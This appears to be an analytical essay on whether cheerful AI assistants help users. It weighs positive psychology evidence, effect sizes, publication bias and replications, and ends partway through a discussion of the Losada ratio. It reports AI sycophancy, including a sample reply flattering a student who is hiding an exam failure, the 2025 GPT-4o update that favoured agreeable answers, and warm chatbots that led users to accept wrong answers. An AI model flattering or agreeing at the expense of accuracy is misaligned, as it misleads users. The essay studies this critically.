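# Do persistently upbeat AI assistants help or harm their users? The evidence from positive psychology

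## What an upbeat assistant is, and what would count as help or harm

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and holds conversations using a large language model, a system that learned to write from huge amounts of text. Many assistants are cheerful by default. A typical reply opens with praise for the question and ends with encouragement, whether the user is planning a holiday or has just lost a job. An *upbeat tone* is cheerful, enthusiastic or optimistic wording that an assistant keeps up whatever the user's situation. Congratulating someone on a new baby doesn't count, because the situation calls for it.

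Some evidence suggests that the tendency is general. *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compared chats generated by language models with human chats, using software that scores how positive a text is. The models' chats were significantly more positive, though less so for two "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The language models were playing ordinary people, not assistants, so the comparison is only suggestive. Fortune (2025) reported that users flooded social media with examples of ChatGPT's "unexpectedly chipper, overly-eager tone" after an update in April 2025.

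Whether such a tone helps or harms people depends on what exactly is in the tone, and on what one counts as help.

### One message, four replies

Suppose a student writes to an assistant, "I failed the exam again and I can't face telling my parents." Here are four possible replies.

| Style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Cheerful | "Don't worry, you've got this! Every attempt brings you closer, and your parents will be so proud when you pass next time!" |
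| Warm, not cheerful | "I'm sorry. Failing again hurts, and it makes sense that you dread telling them. Shall we work out what to say, or start with the exam?" |
| Neutral | "Check the resit deadline and which topics cost you marks. You could give your parents the result and your plan in one conversation." |
| Sycophantic | "You're right not to tell them. You obviously knew the material and the exam was unfair. You don't owe anyone an explanation." |

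*Warmth* is wording that signals friendliness and care. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a warm model as one whose output leads users to infer good intentions. The second reply does this without being cheerful. It also contains *validation*, which means acknowledging that a person's feeling makes sense without necessarily agreeing with their beliefs. The reply treats the dread as understandable but leaves open whether the parents will really be angry.

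The cheerful reply relies on *positive reframing*, which presents a bad event as less bad, temporary or useful. In *Incongruent Positivity*, Almajed and ALdayel (2025) label several varieties in supportive messages, including growth (the failure is a chance to improve), impermanence (the distress will pass) and thankfulness. None of these is bad in itself. If there is a resit in March, saying so is truthful and comforting. Reframing fails when it doesn't fit the person's situation, and Almajed and ALdayel class such replies as dismissive, minimising or unrealistic. In one of their examples, which is very close to the student's case, a person who has failed a test three times and feels hopeless is told that with more self-belief "everything will magically work out". They distinguish this kind of fault in a single reply from "toxic positivity", a general habit of denying negative feelings.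 *Enforced optimism*, a related idea, is positivity pressed on or expected of someone regardless of how they feel.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count agreement as sycophantic only where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. If the exam really did test a chapter that nobody had taught, "the exam was unfair" is correct. So one can't identify sycophancy from the wording alone. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) makes the same point about politeness and empathy generally. Sycophancy doesn't have to be cheerful, either; the fourth reply is, if anything, resentful.

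The neutral reply is also flawed, because it treats what the student said about her parents as only a scheduling problem. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built a test that detects this flaw. It scores each conversation for sycophancy and for "calibrated validation", which means acknowledging what the user shared without exaggerating it or overriding the user's choices. In their example, a user believes that the earth is flat, and his friends have just humiliated him for it. Agreeing with him fails on sycophancy, and a cold physics lecture fails on calibrated validation. A good reply says that the earth is round and is kind about the humiliation. They argue that earlier tests often treated any acknowledgement of feeling as a step towards giving in, which would push developers towards colder models.

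Studies of AI tone often mix these ingredients, which limits what we can learn from each study about cheerfulness. Ibrahim and colleagues made their models warm by *fine-tuning*, which means further training a finished model on chosen examples to change its behaviour, and their examples combined expressions of empathy, informal language and validating phrases. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one, but based its prediction about warmth partly on earlier studies of human-like and extroverted chatbots, which aren't necessarily warm. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) ranked replies from critical to "hyper-sycophantic", but the tone grows more effusive as the agreement grows more complete, so an effect at the top level could come from either the tone or the agreement.

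In principle, researchers can isolate one trait more cleanly with a *steering vector*, a direction they add to a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing text) to strengthen or weaken the trait by a set amount. They still have to check that a vector meant to change cheerfulness doesn't also change how readily the model agrees with users.

### Positive psychology and its exercises

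Arguments for cheerful replies usually draw on positive psychology, the study of what makes people's lives go well. The field took its present form in January 2000, when the psychologists Seligman and Csikszentmihalyi introduced a special issue of the journal *American Psychologist* with their paper *Positive Psychology*. Before the Second World War, they wrote, psychology had three missions: curing mental illness, making everyone's life more fulfilling, and nurturing talent. But from 1946 psychologists could make a living treating mental illness through the US Veterans Administration, and from 1947 the National Institute of Mental Health gave academics grants for research on pathology. They granted that this focus on illness had brought large advances in treatment, but said it had left psychologists knowing little about how ordinary people flourish.

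They also wrote that the new field would not rely on "wishful thinking, faith, self-deception, fads, or hand waving". It is therefore awkward to cite positive psychology as support for telling a student that she is bound to pass next time.

The field's practical product is the *positive psychology intervention*, a deliberate exercise or programme meant to raise wellbeing. Sin and Lyubomirsky (2009), in *Enhancing Well-Being and Alleviating Depressive Symptoms With Positive Psychology Interventions*, restrict the term to activities that cultivate positive feelings, behaviours or thoughts, and leave out treatments that aim to repair something wrong. The best-known examples come from Seligman, Steen and colleagues (2005), in *Positive Psychology Progress Empirical Validation of Interventions*, who recruited 577 adults through a website and gave each of them one task for a week:

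- write a letter of thanks to someone who had been especially kind, and deliver it in person;
- write down, every night, three things that went well and why;
- write about a time of being at one's best, and reread the story daily;
- take a questionnaire on character strengths, then use one of the top five in a new way each day;
- take the same questionnaire and simply use the top strengths more often.

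A sixth group, the control, wrote about early memories. All the participants were volunteers who wanted to become happier, and they did the exercises themselves over several days. Reading "you've got this!" takes no comparable effort. Evidence that the exercises work therefore applies to an upbeat tone only by analogy, and the analogy needs its own support.

### Why assistants drift towards cheerfulness

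Part of the cheerfulness is a product decision. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to keep up a "warm relationship" with users. The rest probably comes from the way companies train on ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some of those signals come from people who judge a single reply moments after reading it. Their ratings can reflect how nice the reply felt, but not whether the student spoke to her parents a week later. OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a further signal for the April 2025 update, and later concluded that this kind of feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers. In its first statement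 about the update, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

A slight preference among raters is enough to make a trait more common in a trained assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain why in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training on ratings). In the usual model of ratings, each reply has a reward r, and the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Idealised training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where β measures how hard the company optimises, and rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Any trait that goes along with higher reward therefore becomes more common.

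An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose half of a model's replies are cheerful, and raters choose a cheerful reply over an equally good plain one 55% of the time. The reward gap is ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.20. With β = 5, the odds of a cheerful reply grow by a factor of e^(5 × 0.20), about 2.7, so 73% of replies are cheerful. With β = 10, the share is 88%. Shapira and colleagues were concerned with agreement with false beliefs, but their theorem holds for any trait that can be scored in a reply, including cheerfulness.

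The premise that raters have this preference is the weaker part of the argument. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a team at Meta, scored how far replies agreed with the user in three large collections of human ratings. In HH-RLHF, a set of crowdworkers' choices that Anthropic collected, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which draws on annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. The scores measure agreement, not cheerfulness. It is plausible that ratings make assistants cheerful, and the mathematics shows that they could, but these data don't establish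 that they do.

### Five outcomes that can come apart

The easiest outcome to measure, and the most likely to mislead, is whether people *like the assistant*, which includes how they rate it, how far they trust it and whether they come back. Before the April 2025 release, OpenAI ran A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare the results. The users seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, released the update, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. Liking also doesn't rise steadily with flattery. In Yu and Rau's study, trust and perceived competence rose and then fell as flattery increased.

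*Momentary mood* is how a person feels right now, such as just after a conversation. *Wellbeing* is how a person's life feels and functions over weeks or longer, and researchers measure it with validated questionnaires. The questionnaire in the 2005 website study had 20 items, each with a range of statements, such as from "Most of the time I am bored" to "Most of the time I am fascinated by what I am doing". That study also shows why mood and wellbeing need to be measured separately. After a week of writing about early memories, the control group was happier and less depressed than before, but a week later it was back where it had started. If measurement had stopped after the first week, the writing would have seemed to make people happy. Sin and Lyubomirsky excluded experiments that only induce a good mood from their review for much the same reason.

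*Symptoms of depression or anxiety* should be measured with a separate questionnaire. Seligman and colleagues describe relieving suffering and increasing happiness as "two separable endeavors", and Sin and Lyubomirsky pooled the results for each separately. An upbeat tone might make contented users slightly happier without relieving a depressed user's symptoms.

The last outcome is the *quality of the user's beliefs and decisions*, such as whether the student knows how likely she is to pass, and whether she tells her parents before they find out some other way. Questionnaires about feelings don't measure this. Yazan and colleagues measured it by giving 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three of them, then recording how often people went along with the wrong answers. People did so more often when the chatbot was warm. The cheerful reply could improve the student's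 evening and earn a thumbs-up while leaving her convinced that she doesn't need to change how she revises.

### How to read an effect size

Since questionnaires use different scales, researchers convert results into a *standardised effect size*. The usual one is d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual scores. If a group that did an exercise averages 52 points on a wellbeing scale, a group that didn't do it averages 50, and the standard deviation is 10, then d = (52 − 50)/10 = 0.2. A variant, g, adds a small correction for small samples and is read the same way.

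A more intuitive version is the chance that a random treated person scores higher than a random untreated one. *Common-language effect sizes* (Vanhove, 2016) traces this measure to McGraw and Wong in 1992. If scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, the difference between two such people averages d and has a spread of √2. The chance is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. For d = 0.2 that is Φ(0.14), or about 56%, compared with 50% for a treatment with no effect. The statistics handout *CL* repeats McGraw and Wong's example that a random young man in the United States is taller than a random young woman 92% of the time, which corresponds to a d of about 2.

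Many older studies report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and here measures how strongly a person's score is associated with being in the treated group. For groups of equal size, r converts to d as d = 2r/√(1−r²).

| d | r | Random treated person scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 0.37 | 71% |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 92% |

Correlations make effects look smaller than they are, but some ways of presenting them make effects look too large. Sin and Lyubomirsky reported an average r of 0.29 for wellbeing, equivalent to a d of about 0.61. They illustrated this with 200 imaginary people, half of them treated, and wrote that 65 of the treated would experience gains, against 35 of the untreated. But 65 and 35 are the numbers from each group who would score in the top half of all 200, not the numbers who would improve. Someone in the bottom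 half may also have gained a good deal.

The number also depends on which studies are published. *Small-study bias* inflates a pooled result because small studies are more likely to be published when they find large effects. *Preregistration* means publicly fixing a study's hypotheses and analysis before anyone collects or sees the data. It guards against a related problem, in which researchers report whichever analysis came out well.

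The effect size d is also an average over people. Suppose an upbeat tone raised wellbeing by 0.4 for three-quarters of users and lowered it by 0.4 for the rest. The average gain would be 0.2, the same as if every user had gained that much, and a company looking only at that figure would keep the tone for everyone, including the users it harmed.

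## Estimating the benefit: how much positive psychology exercises raise wellbeing

Several meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, have estimated how much positive psychology exercises raise wellbeing. Their average effect sizes (d) range from about 0.2 to about 0.6. Most of the disagreement comes from how the analysts handled small studies and what the comparison groups were doing. The lower estimates are the better guide for choosing an assistant's tone.

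### The first large estimate

Sin and Lyubomirsky analyzed 51 interventions, with 4,266 participants, from studies conducted between 1977 and 2008. Some were gratitude exercises that people did on their own for a few weeks, and others were individual therapy lasting more than three months. Across the 49 studies that measured wellbeing, the average r was 0.29 (a d of about 0.61), which means a random participant in an intervention had about a 67% chance of scoring higher than a random person in the comparison group. Across the 25 studies that measured depression, the average r for reducing it was 0.31 (a d of about 0.65). Sin and Lyubomirsky concluded that the interventions "work well".

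Their average gives every study the same weight. A trial of forgiveness therapy with 12 participants, which found an r of 0.84, counts for as much as the website study by Seligman and colleagues, in which 411 people stayed to the end and r was 0.06. Since Sin and Lyubomirsky printed the size and result of every study, one can redo the sum so that each participant counts equally. The average r for wellbeing then drops from 0.29 to 0.17, and the one for depression from 0.31 to 0.13. Sorting the studies by size shows why:

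| Participants in the study | Wellbeing: studies | Wellbeing: average r | Depression: studies | Depression: average r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 18 | 0.35 | 15 | 0.35 |
| 40 to 99 | 17 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.23 |
| 100 or more | 14 | 0.10 | 5 | 0.04 |
| All | 49 | 0.17 | 25 | 0.13 |

The 18 smallest wellbeing studies together had 462 participants, about 11% of the total, but accounted for more than a third of the weight in the published average.

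An innocent explanation for part of this pattern is that individual therapy may work better than a worksheet, and studies of it tend to be small because therapists can't treat hundreds of people one at a time. Six of the seven individual-therapy studies of wellbeing had fewer than 40 participants. The seventh had 57 and found an r of 0.01. But individual therapy can't explain why the pattern also appears among the 28 studies in which people did the exercises by themselves. The average r is 0.27 in those with fewer than 100 participants and 0.09 in the larger ones.

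### How small studies inflate an average

Suppose an exercise raises wellbeing by d = 0.2, and many research teams test it with 20 people in each group. Their results will vary widely by chance. The typical error in d is about √(2/20), or 0.32, so one team might find 0.5 and another −0.1 without either making a mistake.

By the usual standard, a result is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For these teams, that requires a d of at least 0.62, three times the true effect. About 9% of them will reach that threshold by luck. If only those teams publish, the average published effect will be about 0.77.

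Suppose other teams test the same exercise with 200 people in each group. Their typical error is 0.10, so they need a d of only about 0.20. Roughly half reach it, and their average published effect is 0.28. An analyst who finds equal numbers of small and large studies and weights them equally will report an effect of 0.52. Weighting by number of participants lowers the estimate to 0.32, which is still too high because the large studies were also published only if they reached their threshold.

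Real journals do publish some null results, so the inflation is usually milder than this. Sin and Lyubomirsky wrote that the problem was probably present in their data. They calculated that 2,519 unpublished studies with an average effect of zero would have to exist before their wellbeing result stopped being statistically significant, and it is unlikely that so many exist. This is good evidence that the true effect is above zero, but it doesn't show how large the effect is, because a true d of 0.2 would pass the same test.

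Corrections for study size rely on the fact that small studies should overestimate an effect about as often as they underestimate it. A plot of each study's result against its size should therefore form a symmetrical funnel, with the small studies spread out on either side of the average. A lopsided funnel suggests that small studies with poor results are missing. Trim-and-fill estimates how many are missing, adds a mirror image of the surplus good results, and recalculates the average. Another method fits a line through the results to estimate what a study with no random error would have found.

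None of these methods can distinguish the effect of unpublished failures from a real difference between small and large studies. If small studies find larger benefits because they offer more intensive help, correcting for bias will also remove some of the real benefit.

### Stricter analyses of the same field

*Positive psychology interventions* (Bolier, Haverman and colleagues, 2013) included only randomised trials, in which chance decides who does the exercise. It also left out mindfulness, forgiveness therapy and life review, all of which Sin and Lyubomirsky had included. That left 39 studies with 6,139 participants. The effects were much smaller: a d of 0.34 for subjective wellbeing (how people feel about their lives), 0.20 for psychological wellbeing (such as hope, mastery and purpose) and 0.23 for depression. Because the review changed both the quality of the evidence and the kinds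 of exercise, we can't tell how much of the drop came from each. But weighting Sin and Lyubomirsky's participants equally also gives a d of about 0.34, without removing any studies.

Even these figures depend on a few unusual trials. In one, students who wrote about positive experiences on three days ended up 1.3 standard deviations happier than the control group, which is hard to believe. When Bolier and colleagues removed the one or two most extreme results for each outcome, the effects fell to 0.26 for subjective wellbeing, 0.17 for psychological wellbeing and 0.18 for depression. In a separate analysis, they used trim-and-fill to adjust for missing studies, which gave 0.16 for both psychological wellbeing and depression. The signs of missing studies were weaker for subjective wellbeing.

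They also scored every trial on six points of method, such as whether the groups were comparable at the start. Twenty trials were of low quality, 18 were medium, and one was high. The effect on depression fell from 0.47 in low-quality trials to 0.15 in medium ones and −0.17 in the single high-quality trial. The effect on subjective wellbeing did not fall; it was 0.29 in low-quality trials and 0.40 in medium ones, although the gap could easily be chance. So poor methods may explain much of the apparent relief from depression, but they don't obviously explain the gain in subjective wellbeing.

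The trials in this collection most relevant to software are those that recruited people through the internet. Their average effects were 0.06 for subjective wellbeing, 0.09 for psychological wellbeing and 0.11 for depression, none distinguishable from zero. These numbers are rough because each outcome had only two to five such trials, and in some of them about three-quarters of the participants dropped out.

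In a 2016 thesis, *Meta-analyses of positive psychology interventions on well-being and depression*, White reanalysed the studies that each of the two meta-analyses had selected, then extracted the results again from the original papers. Many of the studies were small, and small-study bias was pronounced in many of the analyses. After White took it into account, the effect on wellbeing was an r of 0.10, small but still significant, and the effect on depression was 0.00. An r of 0.10 is a d of about 0.20, or a 56% chance that someone who did the exercises scores higher than someone in the control group. The uncorrected figures for large studies in the table above are similar.

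Readers who compare these papers should check the units. *Mapping the evidence base of positive psychology interventions* lists effects of 0.29 and 0.31 in a column headed d, but these are correlations from Sin and Lyubomirsky's meta-analysis of 51 studies. They look similar to the 0.34 from Bolier and colleagues, but on the same scale the earlier estimate was nearly twice as large.

### Whether bigger syntheses answer the objection

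*Effectiveness of positive psychology interventions* (Carr et al., 2021) later pooled much more evidence, from 347 studies with over 72,000 participants in 41 countries. The programmes averaged ten sessions over six weeks. Afterwards, the effect size (g) was 0.39 for wellbeing, −0.39 for depression, −0.58 for stress and −0.62 for anxiety (negative values mean symptoms fell). Participants still had their gains three months later.

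This result appears to restore something like the older, more optimistic picture, but the number of studies does not protect it against small-study bias. If journals filter results as described above, averaging 347 filtered studies makes the estimate more precise but no less biased. Pooling the existing meta-analyses into a larger one would not help either, since each includes its own filtered studies and many studies would be counted several times. The average also covers very different people. Carr et al. found the largest benefits among people with clinical problems in non-Western countries who went through longer therapy programmes combining several exercises. Someone who asks an AI assistant to fix a spreadsheet is in a very different situation.

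Van Agteren, Iasiello and colleagues (2021) provide a better test in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological interventions to improve mental wellbeing*. They found 419 randomised trials of all kinds of psychological intervention and analysed the general public separately from people with an illness. The trials they could pool had 53,288 participants. In the general public, single positive psychology exercises raised wellbeing by a g of 0.20, and programmes that combined several raised it by 0.28. They rated the evidence for both as high in quality and detected no publication bias in either group. Across all the interventions, results differed little with study quality (0.27 against 0.30).

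That finding is a real answer to the sceptics, at least on whether the exercises do anything. The effect of a single exercise also matches White's corrected estimate for the field as a whole. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of gratitude interventions on well-being across cultures* (Choi, Cha and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the same effect, a g of 0.19, across 145 papers on gratitude exercises. The three analyses share some trials, so they aren't fully independent, but they used different methods and could well have disagreed.

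#### What the comparison group was doing

Much of the remaining disagreement is about control groups. In many trials, the control group is on a waiting list. Its members fill in the questionnaires but get the exercise later. They know they are missing out, while people in the exercise group know they are getting something meant to make them happier. Attention, hope and a wish to please the researchers can raise the exercise group's scores, whatever the exercise is. A placebo activity, such as writing about early memories, gives the control group some of the same attention and hope.

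The choice roughly halves the result, or worse. The table gives effects as d or g; Sin and Lyubomirsky's are conversions from r.

| Analysis and outcome | Compared with no activity or a waiting list | Compared with another activity |
|---|---|---|
| Sin and Lyubomirsky, wellbeing | 0.80 | 0.37 (placebo) |
| van Agteren and colleagues, wellbeing in the general public | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The drop can be steeper for digital programmes. *Application of Positive Psychology in Digital Interventions*, a meta-analysis of programmes for children and young people, found that they improved mindset by a g of 0.53 compared with a waiting list, but by only 0.09 compared with another digital activity. *Gratitude Interventions*, which pooled 27 studies of depression and anxiety symptoms, also found larger effects against waiting lists than against active controls.

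Placebo activities aren't inert. Even the control group in the website study was happier for a while, so comparing an exercise with a placebo may miss part of its effect. That matters when the choice is between keeping a gratitude diary and doing nothing. But the alternative to a cheerful reply is a plainer one from the same assistant, which would still answer the question and pay attention to the user, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for judging tone.

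#### The newest evidence

In *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of randomized controlled trials*, Wilkie, Fisher and colleagues (2026) report results that seem at first to contradict the findings above. Their preregistered analysis covered 183 trials in adults without a diagnosed condition. They found an effect of 0.41 for single positive psychology exercises, twice the figure from van Agteren and colleagues, and 0.31 for combined programmes. A network meta-analysis compares many interventions at once by linking them through the control groups they share.

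Those control groups explain much of the gap. Wilkie and colleagues accepted only control groups that received no intervention, were on a waiting list, had their usual treatment or did something passive like sitting still, so their estimate of 0.41 belongs in the left-hand column of the table. It is also based on only 20 groups of participants, while the earlier analysis included 74 studies.

Wilkie and colleagues judged 60% of the underlying trials to be at high risk of bias and only 7% at low risk. When they dropped the high-risk trials, the effect of combined programmes fell to 0.26 and was no longer statistically significant. The funnel plot was also clearly asymmetric, a possible sign of missing studies. They argue that missing studies probably didn't affect their main conclusions much, because leaving out the small trials barely changed the results. But they counted a trial as small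 only if it had fewer than about 45 participants, and a trial with 50 is almost as affected by chance as one with 40.

Two other analyses found effects closer to the low estimates than to the early one. *The effects of psychological interventions on well-being* includes only trials that used the same questionnaire, the Mental Health Continuum. This avoids mixing questionnaires, which might cause some of the spread between meta-analyses. Across 46 randomised trials of many kinds of psychological help, the effect was 0.25 compared with inactive controls. *Will Happiness-Trainings Make Us Happier?* reports a meta-analysis of programmes that combine several exercises, with an effect on subjective wellbeing of 0.34 overall and 0.26 in the high-quality studies.

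#### How long the gains last

Van Agteren and colleagues found an average effect in the general public of 0.28 right after an intervention, 0.23 at three months, 0.15 at six months and 0.10 at a year, although far fewer trials followed people for that long. So Carr et al. may well be right that gains last for three months, but most of the benefit seems to be gone after a year. Bolier and colleagues saw a similar decline for subjective wellbeing, from 0.34 to 0.22 within three to six months. Wilkie and colleagues couldn't check for a decline because too few of their trials included follow-up measurements.

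This fading is less of a problem for an assistant's tone than for a course of exercises, because the assistant stays cheerful for as long as the person uses it rather than stopping when a course ends.

### From a programme to a tone

For a deliberate programme that members of the public follow for some weeks, a defensible estimate is a d of 0.1 to 0.3 compared with some other activity, and 0.2 is the best single guess. The chance that a random participant scores higher than a random non-participant is between 53% and 58%. Compared with doing nothing, 0.3 to 0.4 is plausible. For symptoms of depression in the general public the estimates are less stable, from White's zero up to about 0.3. (Trials in people who are already depressed are a separate matter.)

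An upbeat tone should raise wellbeing less than these exercises do, mainly because the user makes no effort. Someone who lists three good things each night draws them from their own life, whereas an assistant might write "You're doing amazing!" to anyone. Effort does seem to matter. Van Agteren and colleagues found an effect of 0.20 for the least intensive interventions, which still asked people to do something, and 0.32 for the most intensive.

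Exercises delivered through people's phones during the day are perhaps the closest thing in this literature to an AI assistant, but even their benefits are uncertain. Tomczyk and Ewert (2025), in *Positive changes in daily life?*, found 16 studies of them. Positive feelings rose by g = 0.29, but this estimate came from six studies and was borderline significant. In the five studies that measured wellbeing later, the effect was g = 0.21, which could be due to chance.

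Part of the benefit may also come from expectation, which an assistant's upbeat tone wouldn't create. People who sign up for a happiness exercise hope to become happier, unlike someone asking an assistant about a tax form. The evidence is mixed. In Sin and Lyubomirsky's data, the average r for wellbeing was 0.33 in studies whose participants had chosen a positive intervention and 0.24 in the others, but Bolier and colleagues found no reliable difference.

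The timing also differs. People usually do an exercise at a set time, often in the evening, and can skip it on a terrible day. An upbeat tone comes with every answer, including the answer to a student who has just failed her exam. The averages in these meta-analyses don't measure the effect at moments like that, so 0.2 is closer to a ceiling than to an estimate for an upbeat tone, and the true average could be zero or below.

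The best argument that upbeat assistants could do more good than these exercises is that people may use them far more often. A course might involve ten sessions over six weeks, while someone might consult an assistant twenty times a day for years without having to remember to do an exercise. If each cheerful reply gave a tiny lift, and the lifts added up, the total could in principle exceed the benefit of a short course. These meta-analyses can't rule that out, but they give little reason to expect it. Longer programmes did better in some of them, but they also require more work, so the benefit may not come from exposure alone. Research on very small doses mostly concerns momentary mood. *A multinational megastudy of the effects of gratitude practices on subjective well-being* (2026), for example, tested six brief gratitude exercises on 10,696 people in 34 countries and reported their immediate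 effects on mood and outlook.

Bolier and colleagues point out that even a small effect can matter a great deal for public health if it reaches enough people, and popular AI assistants reach hundreds of millions. A tone that raised average wellbeing by a d of only 0.02 might therefore be worth having, though no user would notice the difference. If a tone lowered wellbeing by that much, the harm would also add up across users.

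## Checking the record: which happiness findings held up when repeated

Popular advice about happiness tends to rest on single famous findings rather than on averages across many studies. Two of these findings could easily shape an assistant's tone. The first is that people become happier if they write down three good things every night. This exercise may still be mildly useful, although the exact instructions probably don't matter much. The second is that people flourish if their positive emotions outnumber their negative ones by about three to one. That ratio came from a misuse of equations that describe moving fluids.

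### Three good things, repeated

In the website study by Seligman and colleagues, only two of the five exercises had effects that lasted six months. People who had spent a week writing down three good things each night, or using their top strengths in new ways, were still happier and less depressed than the control group. Delivering a letter of thanks produced a large improvement that lasted about a month. The other two exercises had little more effect than the control task.

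Six months is a long time for the benefits of a week's homework to last. They may have lasted partly because some participants carried on after the week was over, and those who did gained more. But people are more likely to continue something that is already working, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the extra practice.

The control task raises another doubt. Writing about early memories doesn't sound like a way to become happier, so the control group may have expected less benefit. The memories also needn't have been pleasant. Mongrain and Anselmo-Matthews (2012) repeated the two successful exercises in *Do Positive Psychology Exercises Work?*, using controls that separate these possibilities. One control addressed people's expectations of success. Another, a "positive placebo", had people recall positive information about themselves without doing either exercise.

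The exercises led to lasting increases in happiness, but so did the positive placebo. The exercises did no better than the control condition at reducing depression. Mongrain and Anselmo-Matthews concluded that the exercises may work because, like the placebo, they lead people to think about good things concerning themselves. If so, neither expectation alone nor the specific technique explains the gain in happiness. Expectation, attention and the passage of time could explain all of the improvement in depression.

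FORRT's *Positive Psychology Progress*, an entry in an open-science catalogue of repeated studies, lists this outcome as "mixed". The catalogue lists a repetition in Saudi Arabia by Basurrah and colleagues (2020) as "failed" because participants became happier and less depressed whichever task they did. Of two other online repetitions, one found that the exercises did no better than the placebo. The other found that most of the exercises raised happiness, although depression fell in the placebo group too.

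In many such trials, everyone improves. People often sign up for a happiness exercise when they feel worse than usual, and many would have recovered anyway. Someone whose normal score is 50 might join during a bad week at 45 and return to 50 a month later, whatever she writes in the evenings. Without a control group, her recovery would look like an effect of the exercise.

These results weaken the analogy between the exercises and a cheerful tone, since a stock phrase like "You've got this!" doesn't remind readers of anything good in their own lives. Reminding the student who failed her exam that she passed two harder ones last year, if it's true, would be closer to the exercises. But she would still be reading about the success rather than recalling it herself, and these trials didn't test reminders of that kind.

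### Popular advice under stricter rules

The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, of the University of British Columbia, checked a much wider range of advice. In an interview in Science News' *Time in nature or exercise is touted for happiness*, Dunn said the project began when a journalist asked how rigorous the research behind such advice was, and she realised she didn't know. The two searched the web for the strategies the media recommend most often and settled on five: gratitude, social contact, exercise, meditation or mindfulness, and time in nature.

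They then looked for experiments that measured effects on some part of subjective wellbeing and were either preregistered or large enough to give a reliable answer. They screened thousands of studies, and LAist reported that 57 papers met their criteria.

The shortage of large experiments was worst for three of the most popular strategies: mindfulness, exercise and nature. Almost 95% of the experiments on them had too few participants, according to Nautilus. By a standard calculation, a trial with two equal groups needs about 15.7/d² people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d. That's 63 people per group for a d of 0.5, and about 390 for a d of 0.2, the best single guess for positive psychology exercises in general.

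Few of the strategies came out well:

- **Gratitude** kept some support, mainly for writing messages of thanks.
- **Social contact** also did a little better than the rest, but few of the studies were preregistered.
- **Exercise** raised happiness in one sufficiently large long-term study. Five others, with programmes lasting from two weeks to a year, found no benefit.
- **Time in nature** helped in four sufficiently large studies, but the participants' or researchers' expectations may have influenced the results.

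In a later review for the *Annual Review of Psychology*, Folk and Dunn considered only preregistered experiments. Dunn told Scientific American that research without preregistration can be like shooting arrows at a wall and drawing the bullseye afterwards. Folk and Dunn found surprisingly little support for several common recommendations, including random acts of kindness. Being more sociable still looked promising. The evidence was strongest for giving money to people who have little of it.

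Geoffrey Bird, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, has criticized this filter. He told the Science Media Centre that preregistration doesn't turn a bad study into a good one, and that researchers have ways of combining small studies. He is right that preregistration can't fix a poor control group. In a preregistered trial of walking in a forest, participants still know they are supposed to enjoy the forest. His point about combining small studies is weaker, because small-study bias carries over into the combined result.

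Most of the strategies that Folk and Dunn's reviews found unsupported have had almost no adequate tests, so the reviews don't prove that these strategies fail. The reviews' findings are compatible with the average effect of about 0.2 from the better meta-analyses, since a moderate-sized trial would often miss an effect that small. But they do show that a popular exercise's reputation isn't enough reason to be confident that it works.

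Much larger trials are now possible. The 34-country gratitude trial had enough people to fill seven equal groups of about 1,500, one for each of its six exercises and one for a control. Groups of that size can detect a d of about 0.1. They make chance findings less of a problem, but the trial's results concern immediate effects, so they don't show whether those effects last. People who have just followed instructions to feel grateful may also guess which answers the researchers hope for.

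### The 2.9-to-1 ratio

In a 2005 paper, the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and the consultant Marcial Losada claimed that people flourish when the ratio of their positive to negative emotions lies between 2.9013 and 11.6346, and languish outside that range. They applied the lower limit to individuals, couples and groups of any size. By April 2013 other scholars had cited the paper 322 times. Fredrickson had also written a chapter about the ratio in a popular book, whose paperback subtitle included the phrase "the 3-to-1 Ratio That Will Change Your Life".

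The claim is especially tempting for someone designing an assistant because it came from research on conversation. In the 1990s, Losada studied the meetings of 60 eight-person business teams. Observers behind one-way mirrors coded what people said, including whether each remark was positive or negative. If a healthy ratio really existed, a developer could count the positive and negative statements in an assistant's replies and adjust the tone to match it.

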